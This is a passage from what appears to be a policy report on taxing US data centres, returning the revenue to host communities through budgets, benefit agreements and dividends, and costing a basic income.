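Prince William has the highest rate but collects less than Loudoun because it writes down the taxable value of servers faster. A county that compares only its headline rate with its neighbours' can therefore be wrong about which county collects more.

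The yield also depends on operators continuing to buy servers. If the operator stopped replacing servers for two years, Loudoun's equipment tax on the site would fall from $37 million to $15 million. Data centres pay 45% of all local taxes in the county, according to the Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026). If every data centre there resembled this site, a two-year pause would cost the county more than a fifth of its local tax revenue. The real loss would probably be smaller, since many of Loudoun's sites do ordinary cloud computing and keep their machines longer.

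Walczak says operators can avoid an equipment tax by keeping old servers for longer or by timing their purchases. Loudoun taxes whatever is in the county on 1 January, so servers that arrive on 2 January escape tax for nearly a year.

### Sales tax on servers

In most US states, a business would owe sales tax on the servers it buys if the law did not exempt them. Walczak estimates that, without exemptions, a $1 billion data centre would pay $58.3 million in its first year and $9.7 million a year afterwards, at the national average rate of 7.52%. The later annual figure is a sixth of the first-year figure, which is consistent with replacing equipment every six years. If equipment were replaced every three years, the annual figure would be about $19 million.

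At the same rate, the 100-megawatt site would owe $150 million on its first $2 billion of servers and $50 million a year on replacements. This tax would raise more from the site than any other considered here, but its revenue would be the least stable, because it arrives in a lump during construction and then varies with the operator's purchases. Among states with many data centres, only California broadly charges it.

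Walczak and NTU, a taxpayers' group, defend the exemption on grounds of production efficiency.

### Electricity, water and emissions

Virginia introduced the first state tax aimed at data centres' electricity in July 2026. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) sets the rate at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $11 per MWh, until June 2028. This rate would raise $7.7 million a year from the 100-megawatt site, while a rate of $5 per MWh would raise $3.5 million.

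A tax on electricity use has a steady base, because a data centre uses power whatever its computers are worth. Operators could otherwise avoid the tax by generating power on site, so Virginia taxes that power too and requires them to report it. The law excludes facilities that mainly provide internet access or communications, and operators may dispute which facilities qualify.

Virginia keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds anything above that to the operators in proportion to what they paid. It reaches the cap when data centres use 54.5 million MWh, as much as 78 sites like this one would use. If they used 80 million MWh, the refund would cut the effective rate from $11 to $7.50 per MWh. In *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, Yancey (2026) raises the concern that a state that pays for health insurance this way may acquire a stake in more data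 centres. The cap weakens this concern, because once it is reached an extra data centre adds nothing to the state's revenue from this tax.

Older utility taxes raise little from data centres. Prince William County's *Tax Rates* lists a commercial electricity tax capped at $100 a month and a consumption tax of 18 cents per MWh on large users. The 100-megawatt site would pay about $127,000 a year under the two taxes combined.

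Sweden cut its electricity tax for data centres almost to zero in 2017 to attract them, then ended the discount in July 2023. The standard rate at the time was 39.2 öre per kilowatt-hour, or about $37 per MWh. The 100-megawatt site would pay $26 million a year at that rate, although Sweden charges less in the north, where Meta has a large data centre.

Charges on water use or emissions target environmental harm more closely than a tax on electricity does. The European Union's carbon market covers generators above 20 megawatts of fuel input, including the backup generators at some large data centres. A state could similarly charge for emissions from on-site gas turbines, but the tax would miss emissions from a distant power plant unless it covered that plant too. Operators can avoid a water fee by cooling with air or recirculating the water. The government may want this, but air cooling usually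 uses more electricity. Revenue from either charge falls as operators cut their water use or emissions.

### Receipts, fees and federal tax breaks

A gross receipts tax takes a percentage of a company's sales without deducting its costs. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, proposed one in August 2026 in the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*. At 3%, the 100-megawatt site would pay $30 million.

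Cato Institute (2026) applied the 3% tax to Walczak's $1 billion data centre, which has sales of $220 million and a profit of $33 million. The tax comes to $6.6 million, a fifth of the profit, and in Santa Clara, California, it would bring total taxes to 100% of profit. This assumes the data centre can't raise its prices, but prices would probably rise somewhat because a federal tax would hit its American rivals too. The objection is stronger for a company with thin margins, since it would owe the tax even in a year when it makes a loss.

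Defining receipts is harder when Google or Meta runs a data centre for its own use, because nobody pays for the computing. A company could set a low internal price and owe little, so the tax would need rules for estimating a market price.

A flat facility fee avoids these valuation problems. Under a law Minnesota passed in 2025, the largest data centres pay between $2 million and $5 million a year, depending on their power demand, towards energy programmes for low-income households. A flat fee raises predictable revenue and is hard to avoid, except by building just below a size threshold. But it doesn't grow with the value of the computers, and inflation erodes it.

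Congress could also withdraw tax breaks. Federal law lets a company deduct the whole cost of its servers in the year it buys them (full expensing). According to the Tax Foundation, Wyden would deny this to new data centres, so companies would deduct the cost later. Spreading the deduction for $2 billion of servers over five years would cost a company about $50 million at a 7% interest rate.

The table compares the yearly yields once the site is running normally.

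| Tax | Rate | Yield a year | Share of the site's costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | Loudoun's $0.805 per $100 | $8m | 1% |
| Computer equipment | Loudoun's $4.15 per $100 | $37m | 5% |
| Sales tax on new servers | 7.52%, the US average | $50m | 6.5% |
| Electricity | $5 per MWh | $3.5m | 0.5% |
| Electricity | Virginia's $11 per MWh | $7.7m | 1% |
| Electricity | Sweden's $37 per MWh | $26m | 3% |
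| Gross receipts | 3% | $30m | 4% |
| Facility fee | Minnesota's range | $2m to $5m | Under 1% |

An electricity tax would need to be about $53 per MWh, two-thirds of the assumed price of the power, to match Loudoun's equipment tax.

### Why places give the money up

A tax abatement is a reduction or exemption that a government grants to attract investment. Counties usually abate property tax, and states exempt servers from sales tax. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026) counts 40 states that subsidise data centres.

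Competition between places explains much of the tax discounting for data centres. Suppose a data centre would pay $20 million a year in either of two counties and is equally likely to choose each, so each county can expect $10 million on average. If only one county offers a $5 million discount, it gets the site and collects $15 million, so both have a reason to offer it. When both do, each again has an even chance of getting the site, but can now expect only $7.5 million. Each then has the same reason to offer a second discount, and the bidding stops when the remaining tax only just covers the cost of having the site.

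A state and its counties also have different interests in the exemption, which is a good deal for Loudoun County but a poor one for Virginia's treasury. At Northern Virginia's 6% sales tax, the exemption on the 100-megawatt site is worth about $40 million a year. The county would have received less than $7 million of that, and it collects $45 million a year from the site in property and equipment taxes.

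Virginia's legislative auditors found roughly this pattern. Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026) reports that the exemption saved data centres an average of $811.5 million a year from 2021 to 2025, while the activity it attracted produced $179.4 million a year in state tax. The calculation excludes local property taxes.

Most states set no limit on the total cost, so it grows with the industry. AutoInformed summarises the state figures that Good Jobs First, a group that monitors business subsidies, collected in mid-2026.

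| State | What the exemption costs |
|---|---|
| Georgia | $2.5 billion forecast for fiscal 2026 |
| Ohio | $555 million in 2024, $1.6 billion in 2025 |
| Texas | $1 billion in fiscal 2025, $1.3 billion in fiscal 2026 |
| Virginia | Nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, including local revenue |
| Indiana | $655 million in total by 2025 |

Georgia's forecast was 664% above the one the state had published eight months earlier, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Surge* (2026). That increase implies an earlier forecast of about $330 million. Another 14 states publish no comprehensive figure. Local governments also lose money, sometimes without choosing to. Good Jobs First estimates that Georgia's localities will lose $1.1 billion in 2026 from the state's exemption.

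Property tax abatements are usually smaller. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) describes a typical complex near Atlanta, worth just over $2 billion, that would owe $33.6 million a year, of which local governments forgive $5.9 million. In Oregon, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Meta saved $616 million in property tax between 2016 and 2025. Officials there defend the programme as a temporary tax cut for new investment. Albertine and Held (2026), in *Governor's Data Center Advisory Committee*, credit data centres with 7,600 Oregon jobs paying $213,000 on average, but don't estimate how many would exist without the abatement.

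### The change of direction in 2026

Legislators in at least 25 states introduced bills in 2026 to repeal or restrict the subsidies, and eight states passed one. Maine went furthest, repealing all of its subsidies for data centres. The repeal applies to sites that begin operating from August 2026, according to Thomson Reuters. Washington ended its exemption for replacement servers in July, according to the Uptime Institute's *US states rethink tax breaks amid rising scrutiny and costs* (2026). This matters because a company that replaces its servers every three years will, within a few years, have spent more on replacements than on the original servers. Alabama shortened the period for which a company can use its exemption, and Oregon paused its subsidies pending a study. The governors of Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio paused programmes on their own authority, so a later governor can reverse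 those pauses.

Virginia's Senate voted to end the sales tax exemption early, but the final budget kept it until 2035 and added the electricity tax. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes the result as essentially what industry lobbyists had asked for, and puts the exemption's cost at about three times the maximum the new tax can raise.

### Whether companies would move

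The industry says that companies build where they get tax exemptions. Andy Cvengros, who works on data centres at the property firm JLL, told Fortune (2025) that a state without them is "often a nonstarter" for the largest operators. The cost shares above show why operators fight the sales tax hardest. Charging it would add 6.5% to the cost of the 100-megawatt site, whereas Virginia's electricity tax adds 1% and moving from Loudoun to Henrico would save 2.6%.

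A University of Georgia study for the state's auditors estimated that 30% of Georgia's data centres came because of the exemption and 70% would have come anyway. Because all of them get the exemption, each one it attracts would have to bring in $3.33 of tax for every dollar of its own exemption for the state to break even. In 2025 the exemption cost $474.2 million and brought in $41.5 million in tax, or about 9 cents on the dollar. The audit's own ratio is lower, at 4%. The auditors first published a much better result, which they corrected in January, according to the state's public broadcaster (GPB, 2026). The 30% is uncertain because nobody can observe what would have happened without the exemption. But even if the exemption had attracted every data centre, revenue would have been about $138 million, well short of the cost.

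These claims are consistent. If ten states are almost equally suitable, a 6.5% difference in cost can decide which one gets a site without changing how many are built overall. A state therefore risks losing more sites if it taxes them alone than if all ten do. The industry's threat to leave Virginia lost force in 2026 because other states were tightening their own rules, according to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*.

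Power supply, fibre connections and local consent also limit where companies can build, and all three are scarce in the current boom. Despite Virginia's generous tax exemption, a company in the investment firm Blackstone's portfolio abandoned its part of a planned 2,100-acre campus in Prince William County in 2026, after organised local opposition and a flaw in the rezoning. Microsoft still announced $3.2 billion of new investment in Swedish data centres and AI about a year after Sweden ended its electricity-tax discount, though it might have announced more under the old rate.

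Loudoun's high equipment tax has not driven data centres away either, but the county had decades to build its fibre network before AI arrived, and a rural county that copied its rate might attract none. Even Loudoun has to be careful, because an operator with sites in several states decides every few years where to put its next generation of servers. Changing the rules can also put investors off. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's lobby group, told E&E News that investors want to know the rules years ahead.

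### Who pays, and for what

Who bears the tax depends on how many places levy it. Customers can buy computing from anywhere in the country, so a data centre can't raise its prices to recover a tax that only its county charges. The owner of an existing site therefore bears the tax. An operator planning a new site will offer less for the land, so local landowners bear part of it. If the whole country taxes data centres, every American operator faces the same cost and will probably pass most of it on to customers. At Virginia's rate, the tax on the $300,000 of computing behind the claims office's AI would be about $3,000 a year.

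Critics of subsidies point out that data centres employ few people after construction. Companies using Washington's exemption for urban counties saved $42.4 million and reported adding 53 family-wage jobs, or $800,000 a job, according to *2026 tax preference review* (Whitaker, van Moorsel and Thomas, 2026). Construction also supported nearly 300 temporary jobs. Georgia's exemption accounted for 1,641 jobs in operations, at a cost of $289,000 each in 2025 alone. The cost was $42,646 a job by the state audit's own measure, which includes construction.

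Data centres create few jobs, which is a good reason not to subsidise them but a weaker reason to refuse them. A site with 50 employees adds few children to the local schools and little traffic to the roads once it is built, so the town can spend most of the property tax it collects from the site on other things. But with so few jobs, that tax is nearly all the town gets, and a town that abates it gives up the main benefit.

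Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that lawmakers picked a tax before deciding what it was for. The two main purposes of a data-centre tax require very different amounts of revenue. Suppose the 100-megawatt site needs $70 million of roads, water mains and fire equipment that will last 20 years. Ignoring interest, this infrastructure costs $3.5 million a year, which is what a $5 electricity tax raises.

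The same tax would raise too little to share much of the gains from AI. McWard (2026), in *Data Centers*, a presentation for the National Conference of State Legislatures, gives an estimate that data centres could use over 9% of US electricity by 2030. If the country then uses 4.5 billion MWh, a little more than today, data centres would use about 405 million MWh. A national tax of $5 per MWh would raise $2 billion a year, or $6 per resident. Virginia's $11 rate, applied nationally, would raise $4.5 billion, or $13 per resident. To raise 1% of national income, about $310 billion, the tax would have to be $765 per MWh, more than nine times the price of the power.

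Equipment is a larger national tax base. Wyden's staff expect the biggest companies to spend roughly $700 billion on data centres in 2026. If two-thirds of that went on servers in the United States and every state taxed them at 7.52%, the tax would raise about $35 billion, or roughly $100 per resident. Revenue would fall as soon as the building boom slowed.

Loudoun shows that a local tax can raise much more than local costs without driving the industry out. If the 100-megawatt site cost the county $3.5 million a year, Loudoun would have about $42 million a year left over. That surplus captures some of the money in AI, but it goes to residents of one of the richest counties in the United States.

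## Returning data-centre money to host communities

At Loudoun County's tax rates, a 100-megawatt data centre would bring the county about $42 million a year after the cost of serving it. A host community can pass this money on to residents through its general budget, a fund for a named purpose, an agreement with the developer, cheaper electricity or cash payments. These channels differ in who controls the money and what anyone can do if the money stops.

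| Channel | Who decides | What anyone can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| General budget and lower property tax | The elected county board, every year | The operator owes the tax by law, but residents have no right to a particular tax rate |
| Fund for a named purpose | Whoever writes the law or agreement | The purpose, until a later council changes it |
| Community benefit agreement | The developer and the local government | The contract, though usually only those who signed it can sue |
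| Cheaper electricity | The utility and its regulator, or the developer | An approved tariff binds the utility, while a developer's promise needs a contract |
| Cash | The county for tax money, the developer for its own | A county can vote to stop, and a developer can attach conditions |

The way the money is returned also affects who benefits. If a county cuts its property tax by 10 cents per $100, the owner of a $1 million house saves $1,000 a year and the owner of a $300,000 house saves $300. A tenant saves nothing unless the landlord lowers the rent, whereas equal cash payments would give all three the same amount.

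The county board may not control all of the property tax either. *Tax Impact of Data Centers on Local Communities* (Muchow, 2026) describes a West Virginia formula that divides data-centre property tax among county commissions, school boards and other bodies, in shares that vary by county.

### Loudoun County

Loudoun shows how much the general budget can do. The internet company AOL arrived in 1997, and the fibre-optic network that followed drew in data centres. *Before Breaking Ground* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists guide for local governments, reports that they now occupy more than 25 million square feet, with another 4 million under construction.

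Data centres pay 45% of the county's local taxes and supply about 38% of its general fund, which pays for most services. The Northern Virginia Technology Council, an industry group, estimates that they pay $26 in tax for every dollar of local services they use, compared with $13 in neighbouring Prince William County. The 100-megawatt example also works out at about $13 in tax per dollar of services.

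At Loudoun's rate of $0.805 per $100, the owner of a $700,000 house pays $5,635 a year. If the data centres closed and other taxpayers had to replace their 45% of property tax revenue, those taxpayers' bills would rise by 82%, or about $4,600 on that house. This overstates the saving, because a county without data centres would probably have spent less. Still, *Data Centers in Loudoun County VA Created Significant Tax Reductions for Residents* (2026), from the advocacy group Independent Women, has a reasonable basis for its title.

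Depending on one industry is risky. If server purchases paused for two years, Loudoun could lose a fifth of its local tax revenue. By the same arithmetic, replacing that revenue would add about $2,000 a year to the tax on the $700,000 house. Otherwise the county would have to cut schools and other services that residents have come to expect. A county can reduce the risk by using the steadier tax on land and buildings for salaries, and the equipment tax for one-off projects and reserves. This means a smaller tax cut in good years, which is hard to defend at an election.

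Few places will see savings on Loudoun's scale. In Mecklenburg County, also in Virginia, the county administrator used the phrase "Data Center Dividend" for a budget under which the average taxpaying household would pay almost $100 less than the year before.

### Agreements with developers

A community benefit agreement is a contract in which a developer promises money, buildings or limits on nuisance to the community where it wants to build. The Alaska Municipal League, in its framework *Community Benefits Agreements (CBAs) for High Energy-Use Development in Alaska*, distinguishes three roles for government: convening the talks, facilitating them and enforcing the result. A government that only convenes the talks may have no contract to enforce.

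Developers and governments rarely publish these agreements. The Federation of American Scientists used public-records requests to obtain most of the ten it compared. Five of them show how much the terms vary.

| Place | What the developer pays | What the place gives |
|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20 million to a foundation and a clean-energy fund | No tax break in the agreement |
| St. Louis, Missouri | $30 per square foot, almost $16 million | No tax break |
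| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18 million over the project's life | A 70% property tax rebate for 20 years, worth about $529 million |
| Festus, Missouri | $40 million over ten years and $5 million for a fire station | All the equipment tax for five years, 95% for the next ten and 75% for ten more |
| Frederick County, Maryland | More than $110 million for named projects | A freeze on zoning rules during construction |

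The guide proposes checking that the payments at least equal the tax the government waives. Cedar Rapids gives up about $29 in tax for each dollar that goes into its community fund, so the fund returns only a small part of the city's own money. The deal may still be worthwhile if the developer would otherwise have gone elsewhere, because the city would keep up to about $470 million of property tax.

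The Festus terms look similar when applied to the 100-megawatt site, which would owe about $37 million a year in equipment tax at Loudoun's rate. Over ten years the operator would save about $365 million in tax and pay $45 million. Missouri's rates differ from Loudoun's, but they would have to be about an eighth as high for the payments to cover the lost tax revenue.

An agreement can also move money between public bodies. In Warrenton, Missouri, the sheriff's department would receive $45 million and the emergency services board $30 million, while the school district would get $100,000. Most local bodies would collect only a quarter of the normal equipment tax, though the schools would still gain from taxes on the land and buildings, which continue as usual. Anyone judging such a deal should ask which public bodies helped negotiate it.

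Some of the promises are much firmer than others. In Lancaster, a letter of credit, which is a bank's commitment to pay, backs the developer's $20 million. Marysville, Ohio, can recover up to three years of waived taxes if the data centre shuts for more than a year, and has a claim on the property as security. In Pima County, Arizona, the sums are projections, the developer has sole discretion over how to spend the money, and the county has given up the right to seek a court order requiring the developer to meet its obligations.

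Ownership also matters, because developers often sell sites or lease them to an AI company. In El Paso, Texas, the developer can pass its obligations to a future owner just by giving notice. Frederick County has to approve any transfer in writing, and the obligations bind whoever owns the land. In return, Frederick agreed that it would automatically be in breach of the agreement if a later county board restricted building on the site. The developer also promised to support a future state tax on data-centre equipment, so Frederick may collect more later.

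Much of this remains untested. Several people interviewed by the Federation of American Scientists knew of no data centre that had closed, so apparently nobody has had to collect under a closure clause. The organisation recommends that governments grant tax breaks only if they can reopen the terms after five years. This seems sensible, given how quickly the value of data-centre equipment has changed.

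### Cheaper electricity

Data centres need new power lines and plants, and other customers may pay for some of them. So a first step is to protect residents from higher bills. Most of the state measures the federation reviewed are meant to make data centres cover their own costs, for instance through separate electricity rates.

Some politicians and developers go further. Vivek Ramaswamy offered free electricity to towns that host data centres while campaigning for governor of Ohio in 2026 (Hoplamazian, 2026, *Want an Animal Shelter?*). Free power for 4,500 households, each using 10.8 MWh a year at $170 per MWh, would cost about $8.3 million a year. Spread over the 100-megawatt site's consumption, that is $12 per MWh, close to Virginia's electricity tax of $11. One large site could therefore afford free power for a small town, but not for a city.

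Free power encourages waste and gives the most to the biggest users. A fixed credit avoids both problems. Digital Realty has offered every household in De Soto, Kansas, $1,000 a year in utility and property tax credits for ten years (CBS News, *Data center developer offers residents of Kansas town $1,000 each*, 2026).

### The data-centre dividend

A data-centre dividend is cash that residents of a host community receive from an operator or out of data-centre revenue. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that began with cryptocurrency and now also works on data centres, brought the idea to national attention in September 2026. Its *Surplus Tax Revenue from a Single Data Center Could Pay Every Household* (2026) estimates that rural host counties could pay each household $4,500 to $8,900 a year.

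Sam Lyman, the institute's head of research, explains the plan in Heatmap's *The Case for a Data Center Dividend* (2026). A county would first spend its data-centre tax revenue on schools, public safety and infrastructure. It would then distribute the rest as cash, as credits against property tax or utility bills, or through a scholarship fund. Payments could also go to the people who build the data centre. Lyman addresses the plan to county commissioners, who would decide.

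The estimate is plausible for a small county that taxes a data centre fully. The table subtracts $3.5 million of local costs from the 100-megawatt site's tax and divides the rest among the roughly 8,000 households in a county of 20,000 people.

| Terms | Left over each year | Per household |
|---|---|---|
| Loudoun's rates | $42 million | $5,200 |
| Loudoun's rate on land and buildings, Henrico's equipment tax | $22 million | $2,700 |
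| Loudoun's rates, after two years without new servers | $20 million | $2,400 |
| Loudoun's rate on land and buildings, no equipment tax | $4.5 million | $570 |

A county that waives the equipment tax to attract the data centre loses most of the dividend. If the county had 50,000 households instead of 8,000, each would receive only about $840, even at Loudoun's rates. The figures also assume that the county spends nothing extra on schools and roads, which a poor rural county may need more urgently than cash payments.

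Lyman models the plan on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. But a county that hands out each year's surplus saves none of it. If the county instead saved its $42 million every year for ten years, earned 4% above inflation, and then paid out only the return, each household would receive about $2,500 a year, even if the data centre had closed by then. This is the better design for a county worried about the industry leaving, although commissioners who face an election before the first payment may not choose it.

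President Trump took up the idea in speeches and on social media. On 21 October 2026 he urged companies that want popular data centres to "pay the community, and/or individuals within the community, a 'dividend'", as Euronews' *Trump tells companies to pay 'dividend' to communities* (2026) also reported. A company dividend is voluntary and the company sets the terms, whereas Lyman's county dividend distributes tax that the operator owes anyway, and elected commissioners control it.

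### The offer in Hazle Township

The best-known company offer came before Trump's post. NorthPoint Development wants to build up to 15 data-centre buildings, linked to Amazon, on 1,300 acres in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania. The township rejected the project on zoning grounds in November 2025, and NorthPoint went to court. In June 2026 the company announced a $165 million package that includes $10,000 for every eligible household, according to The Sunday Dispatch's *Project Hazlenut developer anounces $165 million community benefits package proposal* (2026).

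TechSpot's *A developer offered every household in a Pennsylvania town $10,000* (2026) reports that about 4,500 households would share $45 million, but only if the first building wins approval. Another $120 million would follow over 15 years for the police and other local purposes. The payment equals about two months' income for the typical household in Hazle, which earns about $60,000 a year. Brent Miles, chief marketing officer of the developer, NorthPoint, called the payment a direct answer to the question "What's in it for me?"

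Some residents were interested, but many called the offer a bribe. Ed Parks, who lives next to the site, accused the company of trying to "drive a wedge" between people beside the site and those a couple of miles away. Jeff Fasnacht, a retired teacher, said the money "doesn't match how much it's going to tank my property value" (Herzlich, 2026, *Everyone in a Pennsylvania town gets $10K if data center is built*). Others feared they would be helping AI eliminate jobs. Ed Negra, a retired homeowner, thought the offer might backfire by prompting people to look for the project's drawbacks.

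This evidence comes from interviews, and nobody has held a vote on the offer. But the complaint about house prices is easy to check. If a house worth $200,000 loses 5% of its value, the loss cancels the owner's entire $10,000 payment, while a tenant on the far side of the township would get the same payment and lose nothing. Festus has a more targeted remedy, a voluntary buyout programme for homeowners within 1,000 feet of its site. It stays open until three years after the developer gets permission to occupy the building.

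### What voters say they would accept

The news site Heatmap tested the idea nationally in early-to-mid October 2026, as part of a wider survey of 2,500 registered voters reported in *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026). Heatmap asked respondents whether there was a specific sum they would accept, as a one-time cash payment, in exchange for a data centre near them, or whether no amount would be enough.

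Most respondents refused any sum. Among those who would take money, the median request was about $10,000, so NorthPoint's offer was close to what a typical willing person wanted. The average was $146,000 because some people entered the maximum of $999,999. If everyone else had asked for $10,000, only one in seven would have had to enter the maximum to produce that average. Many of the people who entered the maximum were probably refusing too.

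Fewer than half of voters would accept any payment, and about half of those wanted $10,000 or less, so an offer of $10,000 would satisfy about a quarter of voters at most. That is not much more than the share who want a data centre without payment. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, a survey of 3,200 Americans, found that fewer than one in five supported a data centre in their local area and about two-thirds opposed it.

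The poll asked people to imagine an unspecified data centre "near them", and they may answer differently when shown a site plan and offered a cheque. Some may have named a high price as a bargaining position. The question also covered only a single payment, not a yearly dividend, a tax cut or a buyout for the nearest homes. The survey ended before Trump's post of 21 October, so it didn't measure voters' reaction to that. Heatmap adds that Democrats won the midterm elections after attacking data centres, but too many things affect an election for the result to show what voters think of dividends.

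### Compensation, consent and a local stake

The most convincing reason to pay host communities is to compensate residents, who live with the noise, lose open land and may pay more for power, while customers everywhere use the computing. Local jobs are a weak substitute for payment because data centres create few permanent ones. The *Data Center Load Growth Fact Sheet* (2026), from the advocacy group MEIC, quotes an estimate that Virginia's data centres created one direct permanent job for every $54 million invested between 2020 and late 2025. At that rate, the $3 billion site in the example would create about 56 direct permanent jobs.

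Households that a data centre harms more should receive more compensation. Suppose a project costs each of the nearest 100 households $50,000 and the other 4,400 nothing. The total harm is $5 million, far less than the $45 million available. Splitting that money equally would give each household $10,000, which would leave the 100 still $40,000 worse off and give the others a reason to outvote them. A developer could instead pay the 100 in full first, then divide the remaining $40 million equally among all 4,500 households, at about $8,900 each.

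Payment can also make consent more meaningful, but only if a community can really refuse and so ask for better terms. Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, have given themselves some of that power by requiring the city to get their approval before it offers a data-centre developer a tax incentive. The Hazle offer is harder to defend, because the company made it after the township had said no and made it conditional on approval. Officials are supposed to decide a zoning case on noise, traffic and land use, and a payment that depends on approval gives their voters a reason to press them on other grounds.

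A separate argument for paying residents a yearly share of revenue is that it gives them a stake in the data centre, since they receive more when the site prospers and less when it shrinks. A one-off payment of $10,000 gives them no such stake once they have spent it. In Fox News' *Can 'Data Center Dividends' Help Rural Americans Cash In*, Lyman argues for sharing the wealth, saying it can't go only to developers in Silicon Valley.

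Dividends would still divide the money unequally between places. A county with fibre and spare power can charge high taxes and pay its residents well, while its neighbour may get only the traffic and the power lines. Yue and Zeng (2026) argue in *Data centers benefit better-off cities and towns more than rural areas* that places with strong economies already benefit more from data centres. If so, rural residents, to whom the dividend's supporters mainly appeal, would depend more on the payments but have less power to bargain for them.

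### Why a data centre is not an oil well

Supporters often compare data centres with oil and gas. In *Death to data centers?*, Dell (2026) points out that royalties paid to the owners of the minerals under a well helped the American shale boom keep local support. On a typical well run by Caturus, a company that Dell chairs, a quarter of the revenue goes to the mineral owners. Governments collect $40 billion to $45 billion a year from oil and gas. Alaska pays some of its share to residents, North Dakota saves some in a fund, and Texas spends some on schools.

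Unlike an oil well, a data centre can go anywhere with land, power and fibre. An oil company has to drill where the oil is. If a barrel sells for $70 and costs $40 to produce, the $30 difference is mostly economic rent, and a landowner can take a good part of it without stopping the drilling. A county that doesn't want to risk losing a data centre can charge only what its site is worth above the next-best site, plus whatever the county with that site would charge.

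The royalty rates don't transfer to data centres either. A 25% royalty on the 100-megawatt site's $1 billion of sales would be $250 million, but the site has only $230 million left after costs of $770 million. Cameron (2026) makes a related objection to proposals for a national AI wealth fund in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, arguing that technology companies differ greatly from the industries behind Norway's and Alaska's funds.

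Mineral royalties go to people who own the mineral rights, so a neighbour without those rights gets none, even if the drilling disturbs them. Residents near a data centre usually own neither the site nor the servers, so their claim to a share of the money rests on the harm they suffer and on the community's power to refuse the project.

Some places do have something scarce they can charge for, such as Loudoun's fibre or a large available grid connection when companies are short of them. The analogy also works better for a whole country, which can tax AI services sold to its residents wherever the servers are. Dell proposes taxing tokens or computing and putting the money into Social Security, retraining or a national fund.

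Several advocates have money at stake. Dell is managing partner of Kimmeridge, an energy investment firm, and gas producers can sell more when data centres need more power. NorthPoint makes its money by developing sites. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's original field overlaps with the industry because some companies run data centres for both cryptocurrency and AI, and Heatmap presents its dividend as a way to get projects through local permitting. Their arguments may still be right, but a local government should check who produced the revenue forecast before it promises payments.

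### The people who lose the work live elsewhere

The central objection is that people who lose work to AI seldom live near the data centres. For example, a 10% tax on the computing in the data centre that serves 500 claims offices is worth $750 a year to each of the host county's 20,000 residents. The offices have dismissed 25,000 people. If those people are spread across the country in proportion to population, one or two of them live in that county. The number is probably lower in a rural county, because office jobs cluster in cities.

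Paying the tax revenue to the dismissed workers instead would replace only 1% of each one's old salary and leave the host county with no compensation and less reason to accept the data centre. A state could split the revenue, giving the host a fixed amount per MWh and putting the rest in a statewide fund. At $5 per MWh for the host and another $6 for the state, the 100-megawatt site would provide $3.5 million locally, enough for the roads and water mains in the example, and $4.2 million for the fund. In a state of 5 million people, 50 such sites would bring the fund $210 million a year, or $42 per resident.

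## Designing and costing a basic income

A universal basic income of $1,000 a month, or $12,000 a year, for each adult would need a far larger source of money than a tax on data centres. The cost of a basic income depends on who receives it, how much they get, which benefits it replaces, how the payment grows over time and which tax funds it.

The Basic Income Earth Network, the advocacy charity that published Knight's *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (2026), defines a basic income as a periodic cash payment made "on an individual basis". Under this definition, neither a one-off payment of $10,000, like the offer in Hazle Township, nor free electricity is a basic income. Because each person is paid separately, a couple gets two payments, neither partner has to ask the other for a share, and nobody gets more by living apart.

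### Who receives it, and how much

The United States has about 270 million adults. Paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost $3.24 trillion, or 10.5% of a $31 trillion economy. The federal government collects a little over $5 trillion a year, about half of it from the individual income tax, so the payment would cost more than that tax raises.

A plan that pays only adults is not quite universal. Adding $500 a month for each of the country's roughly 73 million children raises the total cost to $3.68 trillion. Limiting the payment to citizens would cut that by less than a tenth and would exclude immigrants who pay the taxes that fund it.

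The amount matters more than the eligibility rules. A payment of $12,000 is about three-quarters of the federal poverty guideline for a person living alone, which is roughly $16,000. Two such payments would put a couple above the guideline for two people. Raising the payment to $16,000 would raise the cost to $4.32 trillion. Paying every adult the $60,000 that a claims worker earned would cost $16.2 trillion, more than half of the country's annual output.

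### What it replaces

A government can pay a UBI on top of existing benefits, abolish some benefits to fund it, or count it towards them. With a UBI of $1,000 a month, a retired worker who draws $2,000 a month from Social Security, the US public pension, would get $3,000 if the UBI came on top and $1,000 if it replaced the pension. If it counted towards the pension, the retiree would still get $2,000, half of it as UBI. Compared with paying the UBI on top, this would save $12,000 a year per retiree, or $600 billion a year if it applied to 50 million people.

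A flat cash payment is a poor replacement for benefits that vary with need. Someone who uses a wheelchair may have costs far above $1,000 a month, and a flat payment would not cover an $80,000 operation. In *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income Security*, Mureithi (2026) supports a UBI but says it is no substitute for good public services or worker protections.

Lawmakers also have to decide whether the payment counts as income when officials calculate other benefits. US food assistance falls by about 30 cents for each extra dollar of counted income. Counting a monthly UBI of $1,000 would therefore cut food assistance by up to $300 a month, about the most a single person can receive.

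| Design | Cost a year | Share of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a month for each adult | $3.24 trillion | 10.5% |
| The same, counted towards 50 million pensions | $2.64 trillion | 8.5% |
| The same as the first row, plus $500 for each child | $3.68 trillion | 12% |
| $16,000 a year for each adult | $4.32 trillion | 14% |
| $60,000 a year for each adult | $16.2 trillion | 52% |

### How the payment grows

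Growiec and colleagues point out that a payment fixed in dollars soon becomes irrelevant in a growing economy. The table shows a $12,000 payment over 20 years, assuming prices rise 2% a year, national output grows 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, and the number of adults stays the same.

| The payment rises with | Value after 20 years, in today's prices | Share of the economy |
|---|---|---|
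| Nothing | $8,100 | 4% |
| Prices | $12,000 | 6% |
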